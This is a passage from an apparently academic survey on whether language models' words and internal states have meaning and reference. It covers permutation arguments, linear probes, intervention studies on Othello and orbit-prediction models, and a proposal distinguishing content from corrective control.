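that is, if every claim in it is also among the claims that the human route yields. Asked for the main inputs to photosynthesis, a model that answers "light and carbon dioxide" is sound but incomplete, since it leaves out water. If it adds "soil", it is no longer sound.

Only people have a further, direct connection to the world through experience. Floridi and colleagues agree with Piantadosi and Hill that a model's states are systematically related. But they reply that human conceptual roles are rooted in perception, action and the practice of giving reasons, and that without these a model has only "shadows of meaningful human language use".

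The diagrams don't establish this, because the user interprets the output in them from the start. They illustrate the view that readers supply the meaning but give no reason to believe it. The definition of soundness doesn't use the arrow for experience, and neither does a person who looks up the capital of Australia in an encyclopaedia. The argument actually depends on the premise that a conceptual role must be rooted in experience before it counts as meaning. Piantadosi and Hill reject that premise, although they agree that perception and agency might make a model's understanding richer. Part of the disagreement may just be about whether something poorer than human meaning should be called meaning.

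Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues against a similar premise, that thinking requires the capacity to sense. He asks whether there could be "pure thinkers", beings that think but have never been able to sense anything and have no mental imagery. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described a man created floating in the air, with his vision covered and his limbs apart, who would still be aware of himself. This man is not quite a pure thinker, because he could see if someone uncovered his eyes, so Chalmers turns to an AI system that has no senses and thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and later proves that there are infinitely many primes.

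Such a system is conceivable, at least on the face of it. Chalmers holds that whatever is conceivable in this way is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise, and he looks for such reasons. For example, thinking might turn out to have a hidden essence that involves the senses. But the evidence about human concepts suggests that some, such as *red*, are partly sensory and others, such as *two*, are not. Externalism gives a good reason to think that having the concept *water* requires some relation to one's surroundings, but it gives no such reason for *two*.

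A sceptic might reply that they can conceive only of a machine that prints proofs, and that whether it judges anything is the question at issue. Even if Chalmers is right, he has only removed one argument against language models, and he doesn't claim to show that they think. They also have inputs, so they aren't pure thinkers. His choice of arithmetic matters too, because being the number two may consist entirely in having a certain place among the numbers, in which case relations could supply all the content. It is hard to believe anything similar about Peano or water.

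### Meaning in a body of text

In *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, Havlík (2023) calls the demand that words be grounded in reference a myth. He argues that pointing and saying "This is a cat" can't give "cat" its meaning, because the word covers indefinitely many animals and the experience is of only one. He locates meaning in a corpus, a connected body of text. A corpus is big enough, or "semantically saturated", when adding more text no longer changes what its words and sentences mean. An expression in it represents only "its place in the complexity of relations to all other expressions".

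Pointing leaves a lot open, as Ostertag's problem about water and oxygen also shows, but it doesn't follow that contact with the world contributes nothing. Havlík also argues that reference is inessential because language models use words well without it, but an externalist will say that their words do refer.

Havlík's theory has particular trouble explaining mistakes. Suppose that every author in a saturated corpus credits Peano with Gödel's theorem. "Peano" then has the place in that corpus of the man who proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and it isn't clear what would make the attribution false. Havlík allows that pointing helps people correlate their language with the world and coordinate with each other, which sounds like much of what other philosophers want from reference.

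### Structures that a system uses

The claim about internal states depends on structural correspondence. Let f assign a thing in the world to each of a system's states. Then f is a structural correspondence if state x stands in relation R to state y exactly when f(x) stands in relation S to f(y). R and S can be different relations, as in a bar graph where taller bars stand for older people. Each "place cell" in a rat's brain is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for adjacent places strongly excite each other. The connections between cells therefore mirror the layout of the rat's surroundings, and according to several models of route planning, the rat uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal.

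Researchers have found that language models' states correspond in this way to colours, places and dates. Williams warns that such correspondences are easy to find and do not by themselves show that the states represent anything. Distances between points in a frog's neural activity might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but nobody would say that the frog represents the asteroids. A language model's states might also mirror colours only as a side effect of tracking how people use colour words, since that use itself mirrors the colours to some extent.

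To represent something, then, a system has to exploit the correspondence, and Williams divides this into two conditions:

1. **Causal sensitivity.** Later processing must depend on the relations between the states. Shea points out that neurons might differ slightly in hue, and that their hues might mirror something. But nothing in the brain responds to the hue of a neuron.
2. **Success relevance.** How well the system performs its task must depend on how closely its states match the things in question.

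As evidence of causal sensitivity, Williams describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. They found that a model answered a question about Poland's capital by adding a certain vector partway through its processing. Without this step, it would have printed "Poland" instead of "Warsaw". When they added the same vector during other prompts, it tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams speculates that the model may be computing the offset from "France" to "Paris" and applying it to "Poland". If so, its output depends on a relation between states and not just on single states.

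Success relevance is harder to show for a text-only model because the model's task is unclear. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone notices for a while. "Warsaw" is then the wrong answer to a question about Poland's capital, but it is still the most probable next word. To decide whether the task is to give true answers or to predict the next word, Williams looks at what training reinforced, much as Coelho Mollo and Millière do. On his view, therefore, only fine-tuning can make giving true answers the task.

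This is how he answers the worry that a model confined to text could represent only text. A match with the world must explain the model's success, and it could do so even if success means predicting the next token. For instance, to continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, a model might start from the real capitals and then adjust its answer away from the truth. Whether any model works like this is an empirical question, and he suggests an experiment. People probably mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra, and Nigeria more often with Lagos than with Abuja. A researcher could therefore push a model's states towards the real pattern of capitals or towards the pattern of mentions, and see which change improves its performance more.

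### Three people and "taller than"

That experiment could distinguish capitals from frequently mentioned cities, but there are stranger alternatives that it could not exclude. Putnam showed how to construct them. Suppose that Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cal, and consider a language that contains only their names, "is taller than", and logical words such as "not", "and" and "everyone". On the ordinary interpretation, "is taller than" stands for the set of pairs

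T = {(Ann, Bea), (Ann, Cal), (Bea, Cal)}

Now let π be the function that takes Ann to Bea, Bea to Cal, and Cal to Ann. Reinterpret each name so that it refers to the person π gives, which means that "Ann" refers to Bea, "Bea" to Cal and "Cal" to Ann. Then adjust the relation to match, so that "is taller than" stands for

T′ = {(π(x), π(y)) : (x, y) ∈ T} = {(Bea, Cal), (Bea, Ann), (Cal, Ann)}

| Sentence | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation | Result |
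|---|---|---|---|
| "Ann is taller than Bea" | (Ann, Bea) is in T | (Bea, Cal) is in T′ | True on both |
| "Bea is taller than Cal" | (Bea, Cal) is in T | (Cal, Ann) is in T′ | True on both |
| "Cal is taller than Ann" | (Cal, Ann) is not in T | (Ann, Bea) is not in T′ | False on both |

Every simple sentence keeps its truth value because, by definition, (x, y) is in T exactly when (π(x), π(y)) is in T′. The truth value of a sentence built with "not" or "and" depends only on the truth values of its parts, and "everyone" still covers the same three people. So every sentence in the language keeps its truth value, and every valid inference remains valid. The same construction works for any number of things and any vocabulary, as long as one adjusts all the words together.

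It also works for hypothetical circumstances. If Cal had been the tallest, T would have been a different set, but one could define T′ from it in the same way. So someone who knew exactly which possible circumstances would make each whole sentence true still could not deduce whom "Ann" refers to. Floridi and colleagues compare answers by these truth conditions, since they treat a claim as a set of possible worlds.

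A text could therefore contain every truth about the three people, and every inference connecting those truths, and still fit six assignments of the names, one for each ordering of the people. This is a problem for Piantadosi and Hill's stronger claim, because relations between words can determine what follows from "Ann is taller than Bea" without determining who Ann is.

The mathematician Max Newman had made a closely related objection in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the unperceived causes of our perceptions. Newman replied that this would tell us almost nothing. Take any relation R on a set D, and any other set S with the same number of members. Pair the members off with a one-to-one function f and define

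R* = {(f(x), f(y)) : (x, y) ∈ R}

Then f is a perfect structural correspondence between R and R*. Three states of a model, ordered by how active they are, correspond to the three people ordered by height, but they also correspond to any three teacups in any order. So if we are told only that the states mirror *some* relation between the teacups, we learn only that there are three teacups.

### What could decide whom "Ann" names

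The obvious answer is that "Ann" refers to Ann because people have used the name in their dealings with her. Putnam objected that if we add "Names refer to what causes their use" to our theory, "causes" is one more word that we can reinterpret. David Lewis replied that causation itself, not anyone's theory about it, is supposed to connect the name to Ann. Lewis's reply seems right to most externalists. It lets a model's words refer by way of the people who wrote its training text, but reference then depends on something besides relations between words.

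Lewis also thought that some relations are more natural than others, and that an interpretation is better if it assigns natural ones. Being taller is a natural relation, whereas T′ looks like an arbitrary list. This criterion excludes a great many permutations, but apparently not all. If we swap Ann and Cal and leave Bea alone, "is taller than" stands for {(Cal, Bea), (Cal, Ann), (Bea, Ann)}, which is the relation of being *shorter* and is just as natural. In a richer language, the swap would probably give some other words less natural interpretations. If Ann plays the violin and Cal does not, "plays the violin" needs a new interpretation too, and the more words need one, the less likely it is that they all have a natural one.

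Fixing what a few words refer to could also rule out many of the possible assignments. If something ties "Ann" to Ann, only two of the six assignments remain, and if something also ties "Bea" to Bea, only one does. If "is taller than" stands for being taller, none of the names needs fixing, because only one assignment makes all the sentences true. Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2021 study by Patel and Pavlick in which language models needed only a few grounded examples to align their own structure with a real one. This result supports a modest version of Piantadosi and Hill's view, on which models learn most of the pattern from text but something else has to link a few words to the world.

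Successful action can help rule out permuted interpretations. Suppose that only Ann can reach the top shelf, and someone says, "Ask Ann, she is taller than Bea." Under a permuted interpretation in which "Ann" refers to Bea, the sentence is still true, but the listener asks Bea, who can't reach the shelf. The same kind of test applies to place cells, because a rat using them to navigate either reaches the food or doesn't.

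A text-only model is in a weaker position, because success for it means printing the right sentences. If "right" means true, those sentences are also true under the permuted interpretation. The reason to favour the ordinary interpretation is that people who check the answer "Warsaw" look into facts about Poland, not about whichever country a permuted scheme assigns to the word "Poland". They can do this because their own words already refer. So for a text-only model, Williams's conditions seem to need to be supplemented by causal links that run through people.

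### Referential profiles

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* argues that reference depends on both causal links of this kind and a rich pattern of relations. Its central notion is a "referential profile", a structured set of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, emotional attitudes, social uses and habits of correction. Through its profile, an expression or a whole discourse comes to refer to some thing or situation. The paper rejects the view that reference is a line from one word to one object. It argues that because we can't inspect other people's private mental images, we judge what they are talking about from how they draw distinctions, answer questions and accept corrections.

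The permutation argument gives some support to this, because one cannot reinterpret a name without reinterpreting the words around it. But a model has no perceptions or memories of Paris, only what people's perceptions and memories have left in their writing. On its own, that part of the profile would be a very large conceptual role, and one could permute it like any other. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* accepts that mathematics can't create reference from nothing, and calls the reference that a model gets through people's writing "derivative". The profile then explains how a particular context leads the model to select and combine what it has inherited, a question that causal history leaves open.

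### Matching one model to another

Recent work on embeddings, the vectors that models assign to words or passages, might seem to make anchors unnecessary. Piantadosi and Hill mention a 2017 method that aligned word vectors from two languages well enough to translate between them, without using known word pairs. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for different models' embeddings of text. Its method, vec2vec, learns to translate one model's vectors into another's without examples of the same passage encoded by both. Training pushes the translated vectors to resemble the second model's own, and to match the original vectors when translated back.

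This can work only if the two clouds of vectors have irregular and similar shapes, so that there is essentially one good way to lay one over the other. Shuffling the vectors would ruin the fit, but the permutation argument involves shuffling the referents while the vectors stay in place. The distances stay the same, but the vectors and distances stand for different things. Researchers aligning two models decide in advance to match distance in one with distance in the other, but nobody has given us the relation in the world that a model's distances should be matched with.

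*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as networks improve, even vision models and language models increasingly represent the same items as similar. It suggests that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) object that common measures of similarity between networks rise with network size even when there is no real agreement. After correcting for this, they still find agreement on which items are close neighbours, but much less on the overall geometry.

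Comparing a language model with a vision model is more useful than comparing it with a second language model, because horses helped to cause the photographs of horses that the vision model learned from. If some of the vision model's states represent horses, a good match between the two models could show which of the language model's states correspond to them, although the link to horses would then come from the photographs.

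Even a perfect match between the vectors of two text-only models would not settle what their words refer to. The vectors of a model from Earth and its double from Twin Earth would align without error, although on Koch's view the two models use "water" to refer to different liquids.

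## Experiments on the internal states of text-trained models

Suppose that BERT, an early Google language model, has learned to judge whether sentences are grammatical but wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher explains the mistake by saying that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding uses this invented case to ask what would make such an explanation true. Some state inside BERT would have to stand for the word's part of speech and be wrong in this case. Engineers commonly call any activity between a network's input and its output a "representation", so calling a state by that name doesn't show that it stands for anything.

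Harding divides the network at some layer. The layers below it turn the sentence into a vector of activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs, and the layers above turn that vector into an answer. On her account, the activations represent a property of the input if they meet three criteria:

1. They carry information about the property.
2. The network uses that information to perform its task.
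3. They could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

She treats these as building blocks that many theories of content share, and leaves the details to each theory. BERT's activations misrepresent "waltzes" if they lead the upper layers to process the sentence as though the word were a verb.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third criterion, arguing that saying a state represents or misrepresents something does not explain anything by itself. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about what a state represents less general. This objection seems fair, since we would like to say that the same state marks nouns whether BERT is judging grammar or doing something else. But the third criterion is still needed here, because most theories of content require that a state can be wrong. It is also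 the hardest to test, because we have to know what a state is about before we can call it wrong.

### Reading a property off the activations

The usual test for information is a linear probe. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations carry the latitudes of cities. She gives the model a few thousand city names, one at a time, and records the activation vector hᵢ for each. She then looks for the vector w and the number b that minimise

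Σ (w · hᵢ + b − yᵢ)²

where yᵢ is the latitude of city i. The probe is just w and b, and fitting it leaves the model unchanged. She then tries it on cities she left out and measures how well it does:

R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here ŷᵢ is the probe's estimate and ȳ is the average latitude. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does only as well as guessing the average for every city scores 0. For a property like being a noun, the probe sorts activations into classes instead.

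A probe can score highly for several reasons that have little to do with what the model represents. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues point out in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) that a probe can fit even random vectors if they have more dimensions than there are examples. Testing the probe on new examples guards against this, as does running the same probe on an untrained network. A probe more complicated than a weighted sum may also compute the information itself instead of reading it from the activations. If a model's activations stored only the list of moves in a board game, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules and compute the position.

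Even a valid probe score shows only that the activations contain the information. The spelling "colour" carries information about where a writer comes from, but a model translating the sentence into French may not use it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, add that one can often read many different properties off the same activations, and a probe can't show which of them the model relies on.

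Quigley and Maynard (2026) argue in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* that a probe brought in for a test belongs to the researcher, not to the model. If the probe turns activations into latitudes, the researcher has interpreted the activations, and she needs further evidence to show that anything in the model interprets them in the same way. This is very close to Harnad's complaint about symbols whose meaning depends on an outside interpreter, who in this case is a researcher using a regression.

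### Changing the activations

To test whether a network uses a state, researchers change it and see what happens to the output. Consider a network that receives four faces and has to say whether the two pairs are alike in one respect, so that the answer is "yes" if both pairs show matching expressions or if neither does. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a task of this kind and a state, B₂, that seems to record whether the second pair matches. A researcher could check this in four steps:

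1. Give the network faces whose first pair matches and whose second pair does not. The correct answer is "no".
2. Give it other faces, whose second pair does match, and record B₂.
3. Run the first set of faces again, replacing B₂ with the recorded value and leaving everything else alone.
4. See whether the answer changes to "yes".

If it does, and does so consistently over many such swaps, the rest of the network treats that value of B₂ as a sign that the second pair matches. The swap also shows how such a state can be in error, since the two faces still don't match but the network answers as if they did. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* says it is natural to describe this sort of case as misrepresentation. One could treat BERT's mistake in the same way. If correcting the state for "waltzes" from verb to noun made BERT accept the sentence, that would be good evidence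 for the researcher's explanation.

The claim that B₂ is about faces, however, assumes that the network's inputs already stand for faces. Swapping values shows only what role B₂ plays between input and output. Similarly, an intervention on a language model can show that a state plays the role one would expect of a state about Warsaw, but whether the state is about the city or the word "Warsaw" depends on what connects the model's inputs and outputs to the city.

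Interventions also provide little evidence about why training kept a state. Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory requires that training kept it *because* of the information it carries. Quigley and Maynard distinguish this from whether a mechanism contributes to success now. In a pilot study of pretrained word vectors, they found evidence that the mechanism they had picked out does contribute, but could not show that this was why it had survived training. Showing that would require controls on the training itself, such as checking whether the mechanism still develops when it no longer helps.

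### Colours, places and dates

In 2021, Abdou and colleagues gave three text-trained models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, prompts that mentioned colour terms such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive". They compared the distances between the resulting activations with the distances between the colours in CIELAB, a three-coordinate system in which colours that look alike lie close together. Williams reports that two methods of comparison each showed a modest but statistically significant match.

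The result counts against the view that text contains no information about how colours look. It gives almost no reason to think that the activations are about colours rather than colour words, since people's use of the words mirrors the colours too. Abdou and colleagues also measured only a correspondence, so their result bears on Harding's first criterion but not the second.

Gurnee and Tegmark's 2023 study of space and time has the same limits. They gave text about landmarks and events to two families of text-trained models, Llama 2 and Pythia, and trained linear probes to read locations and dates from the activations. Along some directions, the activations even put events in chronological order. This result is more striking than the one about colours, since latitude seems further removed from how people use a city's name. Still, people tend to mention neighbouring towns together, and many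 web pages state a town's coordinates. A better test would use two neighbouring towns on either side of a closed border, if people rarely wrote about them together and the training text never said where they were.

Later work has also looked for evidence that models use their internal states. In 2022, Meng and colleagues changed particular activations and traced the effects on a model's output to identify the states that represent facts. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick went further in an experiment on capital cities by adding a vector, which changed some of the model's answers. Often the answer stayed the same, but the correct capital still rose in the model's ranking of possible next words.

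The method failed less often on some other relations, including turning a verb into its past tense. "Went" is the past tense of "go" only because of facts about language. If the same kind of arithmetic produces both "went" and "Warsaw", finding that arithmetic is no evidence that the model treats Warsaw as anything more than the word that goes with "Poland". It is also no evidence against this, because one mechanism could handle both kinds of fact. Williams therefore proposes to test cases in which a country's capital is not its most often mentioned city.

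### Othello boards

Board games give researchers a complete record of what is true at each point, which ordinary text does not. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over some of the opponent's discs, so a list of the moves so far fixes the colour of every disc. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next move from such lists, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They used probes to recover the position from the model's activations. When they changed the activations to match a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new position. This is evidence that the activations carry information about the board and that the model uses this information to predict moves. For a while, it was the best-known evidence that predicting text can produce a model of what the text describes.

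In a follow-up the same year, Nanda and colleagues found that a probe's success depends on how the researcher describes the board. Probing for which discs are black gives a different result from probing for which discs belong to the player whose turn it is, though anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other. A probe's failure may therefore only mean that the researcher tested for the wrong property. In 2024, other researchers described an Othello model's computations as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules, rather than a coherent model of the game.

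Vafa and colleagues approached the question from outside, by testing how a trained network learns something new. They trained five kinds of network on 20 million Othello games, after which the networks' preferred moves were almost always legal. They then made up 100 small tasks. In each task, they gave every board position a label of 0 or 1 at random, and fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled lists of moves. A network that generalises by position should give the same label to any two lists that lead to the same position, whatever that label is. Let φ(x) be the position that list x leads to, and m(x) the label that the fine-tuned network gives to x. Vafa and colleagues measured two things across all the tasks:

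- respecting the position: P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))
- distinguishing positions: 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

They rescaled both so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect. Both measures are necessary, since a network that always output 0 would score perfectly on the first and fail the second. All the lists in the test were reorderings of the same ten opening moves, because otherwise a network that only detected when two lists contained the same moves would have appeared to represent the board.

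The transformer did badly. For comparison, they fine-tuned a second copy that had never seen a game. They also fine-tuned both copies on more natural questions, such as which colour has more discs:

| Transformer | Respecting the position | Distinguishing positions | Accuracy on which colour has more discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on games | 0.708 | 0.843 | 75.4% |
| Trained on games | 0.703 | 0.624 | 95.6% |

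Learning Othello did not help this network at all on the random labels, although it helped some of the others to respect the position. Vafa and colleagues conclude that their networks do not generalise by the board. But the last column is hard to reconcile with the idea that training taught the transformer nothing about the position. Random labels may be an unusually hard test, because a network could keep track of the discs and still use something easier when given 100 arbitrary labels. The low scores are good evidence that the position isn't what the transformer most readily generalises from, and weaker evidence that it has no state for the position.

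Vafa and colleagues suggest that the transformer instead relies on which moves are legal. It distinguished pairs of different positions with the same legal moves less well (0.458) than pairs whose legal moves differed (0.625). When they fine-tuned a network to print the whole board, the printed board often had some discs wrong but still allowed the correct legal moves. A transformer can work this way because it has access to the whole list of moves at every step and doesn't need to carry a finished board forward.

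In Othello, the set of legal next moves is closest to a fact about the text, since it determines which tokens can come next, while the positions of the discs are closest to a fact about the world. The Othello results therefore suggest that a network trained on prediction represents the world only as far as prediction requires. This gives some support to the critics who say that pre-training produces states about text, but it isn't decisive, because working out the legal moves takes a good deal of information about the discs.

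Results from even a perfect Othello network might not apply to language models. The network's training text is always true, because every listed move was made, and it always gives enough information to work out the entire position. Ordinary text includes false sentences about Peano and leaves out nearly all facts, such as what he ate for breakfast on most days. A probe that finds the Othello position is finding something the text already determined. One could call this a fact about the board or a summary of the moves, and in a computer-generated game there may be no board beyond what the moves describe.

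The permutation problem also arises on a small scale in Othello. If we let the name of each square stand for its mirror image across a diagonal, every legal game is still legal. A network therefore could not determine from any list of moves whether the names refer to the original squares or to their mirror images.

### Planets and the law of gravity

One reply to the critics of pre-training was that the world best explains the text, so a good enough predictor will come to track the world. Vafa and colleagues' main experiment bears on this, using the history of astronomy as a comparison. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

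F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Newton's law also applied to problems unrelated to predicting orbits. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has likewise learned something that applies to other problems.

Researchers trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as sequences of coordinates. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions were poor. In a larger version of the experiment, they fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used a program that searches for formulas to find a law that fit its predictions. The program found a different law in each of five samples. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), doesn't include distance.

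As a control, they applied a very simple learning method to the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search then recovered Newton's law in all five samples. So the data and the search were good enough, and the failure seems to come from the transformer, which had apparently learned a collection of rules that work for orbits but do not carry over to forces.

Liu and colleagues later found that part of the failure came from the way Vafa and colleagues had presented the coordinates. Vafa's group had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token with its own random starting vector, so the network initially had no information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes to the trained model's token vectors and found an R² of only about 0.86 for each coordinate, which turned a circular orbit into four blurred clumps of points. A model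 can't discover a law about distance if it doesn't represent how far apart points are.

They then measured what it takes to learn such a map, using small transformers trained on simple waves. With D training tokens and V bins, the error in the map roughly followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D⁻¹·¹⁵ · V¹·³³

so doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. This is suggestive for language models, whose tokens also start with random vectors, though nobody should expect the same exponents for words.

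For their main result, Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added some noise during training to keep its errors from accumulating, and varied how many past positions it could use. They probed it for Newton's quantities, the size and direction of the force, and for Kepler's, such as the lengths of the ellipse's axes:

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
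|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network seems to compute forces when it sees only recent positions, and to fit an ellipse when it sees a longer history. This is evidence that transformers can learn Newtonian quantities from prediction. However, the researchers had to supply the map of space and the restriction to recent positions, and their simulated star always has the same mass, which makes the law simpler than the one in Vafa and colleagues' data. They also didn't repeat the test of learning a new task. The evidence comes entirely from probes, so it doesn't show that either network uses the quantities the probes found. The table illustrates this difficulty, because in both networks probes can recover the "wrong" theory's quantities with an R² of about 0.9, which would count as a success in many studies.

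The network that fitted ellipses also made the better predictions, so better prediction does not always lead towards the underlying law. Anyone who replies that a good predictor will track the world therefore needs to say which parts of the world it will track. But a network can fail to find Newton's law and still have states about planets. Kepler didn't know the law of gravity, and he was certainly writing about Mars. The elliptical shape of an orbit is a fact about it, just as the force involved is. These experiments measure how much of the structure behind the data a network has recovered, but they don't show whether its states are about planets.

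Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three commercial language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, along with the magnitude of the gravitational force at ten of them, and had to predict the magnitude at the rest. The models weren't told that the numbers were forces, but anyone who guessed this could calculate the other forces from the distances, because the masses in a solar system are constant. Most of the models' answers were poor.

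The inverse-square law surely appeared many times in these models' training text, and they could have stated it if asked. The test suggests that being able to state a law doesn't guarantee recognising when it applies. The result calls for caution, since the test involved five solar systems and models that are now more than a year old, and many people who know Newton's law would also fail to recognise an unlabelled column of forces.

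### Features that people know through their bodies

If text leaves most facts out, it should leave out some kinds more than others. People write a great deal about whether funerals are sad, and much less about which muscles they use to climb stairs. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words, using human ratings from two existing collections, the Glasgow Norms (829 participants) and the Lancaster Norms (3,500 participants). The ratings cover features that do not depend on the senses or movement, such as how pleasant a thing is, and how far people experience it through each sense and through actions with different parts of the body. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI and PaLM and Gemini from Google, according to PolyU, the Hong Kong university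 where several of the researchers work.

The models resembled people most on features unrelated to the senses or movement, less on sensory features, and least on movement features. Models that had also learned from images were closer to people on the visual features. That fits the idea that images supplied something text lacked, although GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways.

This study examines models' outputs, not their internal states, so it can't show whether any state meets Harding's criteria. It does help show which facts models learn from text. The pattern counts against a strong version of Piantadosi and Hill's view, on which text would preserve nearly everything about a concept. But Piantadosi and Hill accept that models lack some aspects of a word's role, and the pattern fits well with this more modest view.

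The study gives less support to the claim that a model's states are only about words. Rating "stairs" for leg movement measures how people experience stairs, and a model can get this badly wrong and still have states that are about stairs. Someone who has used a wheelchair all her life might rate the word differently from most participants, but that wouldn't show that she cannot think about stairs.

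## Why having content differs from being able to correct errors

Suppose that one of a text-only model's internal states is about Warsaw and leads the model to print "Warsaw is the capital of Poland." The sentence is true today, but it would become false if Poland moved its capital to Kraków. The state would still be about Warsaw, but that would not reveal the mistake.

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, builds a general argument on this gap. The paper is a preprint from August 2026, so it is one recent proposal that other philosophers have had little time to examine. Reynolds doesn't dispute the arguments that models' words refer or that their states have content. He claims that those arguments, even if they succeed, leave open whether a system can catch a new mistake. In outline:

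1. Whether a word refers or a state has content depends on such things as the history of the word or what training selected the state for.
2. Whether a system can catch a new mistake depends on whether the facts can still affect what it produces.
3. A word can keep its history, and a state its function, when the facts can no longer affect the output.
4. Therefore having content does not guarantee being able to catch a new mistake.

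Anyone who accepts the first premise should probably accept the rest. But some philosophers think that being able to detect mistakes is part of what gives a state content, so they would say the first premise is incomplete.

### Arrangements and answerability

Reynolds attributes the ability to correct errors to an arrangement rather than to a model. An arrangement is a language model together with any prompts, records, tools, sensors, checking programs and reviewers used for a particular task. The same model can belong to one arrangement that catches mistakes about drug doses and to another that catches none. Something counts as part of the arrangement only if it can still affect the output or what people do with it. Without that limit, every chatbot would count as able to correct scientific errors, because some scientist somewhere could recognize them.

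An output is answerable to its target, the thing it is about, to the extent that a mismatch between the two can affect what the arrangement produces, accepts or withdraws. A model may inherit part of this influence from its training text. Doctors have revised their estimates of normal body temperature as thermometers and calibration standards improved, and a model trained on medical text will tend to give the revised figures. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability. It requires that the earlier corrections aimed at the facts, so a causal connection to the past is not enough. A model trained on propaganda, for example, inherits the effects of revisions made to please an audience or a party.

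A system's answerability is live when a new mismatch between what it says and the facts can affect its current output. Corrective control requires more, because the system must also be able to detect the mismatch and repair it. An encyclopaedia that prints Peano's name in place of Gödel's has corrective control only if we count its publisher as part of the system and accept that the correction must wait for the next edition.

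### The same sentence from a laboratory and a model

One of Reynolds's examples keeps the content of a sentence fixed and varies the sentence's source. A chemist wants to know how much lead is in a sample on her bench. A laboratory with a calibrated instrument reports, "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." She also asks a text-only model, which prints the same sentence because such figures are common in laboratory reports. Her question presumably makes "the sample" refer to the same thing in both cases, so both sentences are true in the same circumstances.

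The laboratory's figure will normally be close to the amount of lead in the sample, while the model's will be 3.2 whether the sample contains 0, 3.2 or 50 milligrams. The laboratory can still be wrong, for example if its instrument has drifted and reads 3.2 for a sample containing 4.1. But the staff can discover this by measuring a standard with a known amount of lead, use the log to work out when the drift began, and withdraw the reports issued since. Even if the model happened to be right when the laboratory was wrong, its sentence would still be only weakly answerable to the sample.

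Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reject the comparison because they think the model's sentence has no literal meaning. If it does have one, the example shows that two sentences can have the same content even though the facts constrain them in very different ways.

### A fact that changes after training

Once training has ended, the probabilities that a text-only model computes depend on only two things, the text *x* in front of it and its parameters θ:

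p(next token) = f(x, θ)

Suppose the developers finish training in June and Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków in July. Newspapers report the move and publishers redraw their maps, but this could change θ only through further training, and there isn't any. In August, a user asks for the capital of Poland in the same words she would have used in June. Since *x* and θ are the same as before, so are the probabilities, and the model prints "Warsaw". A more capable model would do no better unless its training text had already contained news of the plan.

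The user can tell the model about the move, which changes *x* and may change the answer. Reynolds accepts that a correct objection of this kind can give the arrangement corrective control, but only for that conversation. The parameters stay the same, so the next user gets "Warsaw" again unless other software saves the correction and adds it to later prompts. The model also depends on the user to be right. Pepp suggests models may come into contact with things through what users type about them. Reynolds regards this contact as inherited, because the user did the perceiving, and if she perceived wrongly, nothing in the exchange reveals the mistake.

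Training can involve corrective control. Developers may reward a model for computer code that passes tests, or for proofs that a checking program accepts. During training, the tests or the checking program detect mismatches, and the training procedure changes the model's parameters in response. Afterwards, the model keeps the benefit only as an inherited constraint. It may add up a column of prices correctly, but it can't tell whether they are today's prices. Reynolds makes the same point ("What isn't on the wire can't correct what is") about Bender and Koller's octopus and about Izzy, who both depend on what other people send them.

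### The thermometer whose alarms nobody heeds

Reynolds divides corrective control into five conditions and illustrates them with a thermometer connected to a monitor that checks it for drift. Suppose that the thermometer is in a refrigerator for vaccines. The conditions are easiest to understand by imagining how each could fail:

1. **Target access.** Changes in the thing that matters must reach the arrangement. This fails if the monitor's own sensor is in the corridor.
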